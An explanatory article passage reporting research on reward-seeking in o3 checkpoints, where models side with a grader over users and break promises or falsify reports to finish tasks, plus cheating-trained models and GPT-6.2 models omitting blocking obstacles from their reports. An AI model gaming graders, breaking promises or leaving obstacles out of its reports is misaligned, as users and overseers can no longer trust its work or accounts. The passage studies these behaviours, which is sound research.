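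They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If p₁ is how often the first copy used a style that its grader liked, and p₂ is how often the second copy used that same style when its grader disliked it, the measure is

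gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. Users were given the opposite preference, so the model can't have adopted the grader's style on the assumption that users would like it too. The documents described only what each party wanted, so the model couldn't just copy an AI's behavior from them.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They tested conflicts between the grader and, in turn, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some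 longer agent tasks. Results changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

The same method gave a more worrying result for honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't complete its coding task without it. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this.

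| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap rose from about 0.75 to 4.2 on the scale used for the coding styles. A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it much less honest. Its behavior changed a lot when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, more often than the early checkpoint did. Reinforcement learning had made its honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a reward. An ordinary test of honesty could miss this if the model assumed that the test rewarded honesty.

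Later checkpoints might also respond more strongly because they learn more from the documents or reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues found that none of these explanations adequately accounted for the results. They had also checked the method on models deliberately trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but in three of four sets of tasks it gave slightly negative results for a model trained to favor users over the grader.

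In a related experiment, they studied a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the unmodified model. Training a model to exploit one grader evidently made it more responsive to graders in general, though the effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5.

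All the o3 results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints are not the model OpenAI released. The results show what reinforcement learning can do without safety training, but not how much of the tendency later safety training would remove, or whether that training would mainly teach the model that graders reward good behavior.

### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent can also mislead the person it works for while staying within its permissions. Suppose someone asks for a sales summary based on three spreadsheets, and one of them is missing. If the agent writes the summary from the other two without mentioning the missing file, it has done nothing unauthorised, but the user will probably take the total as complete.

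OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests.

OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to carry out unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. Omissions in a model's reports are harder for a user to catch than an unauthorised payment, which leaves a record. A confident report that leaves something out looks the same as a complete one unless someone repeats the work.

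Training that rewards a finished product could encourage such omissions, because a grader that has no information about the missing file may rate a summary higher if it leaves out the warning. OpenAI's results don't establish that this was the cause, because they compare released models that have all been through post-training and can't isolate the effect of one stage. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could often report an obstacle when told to.
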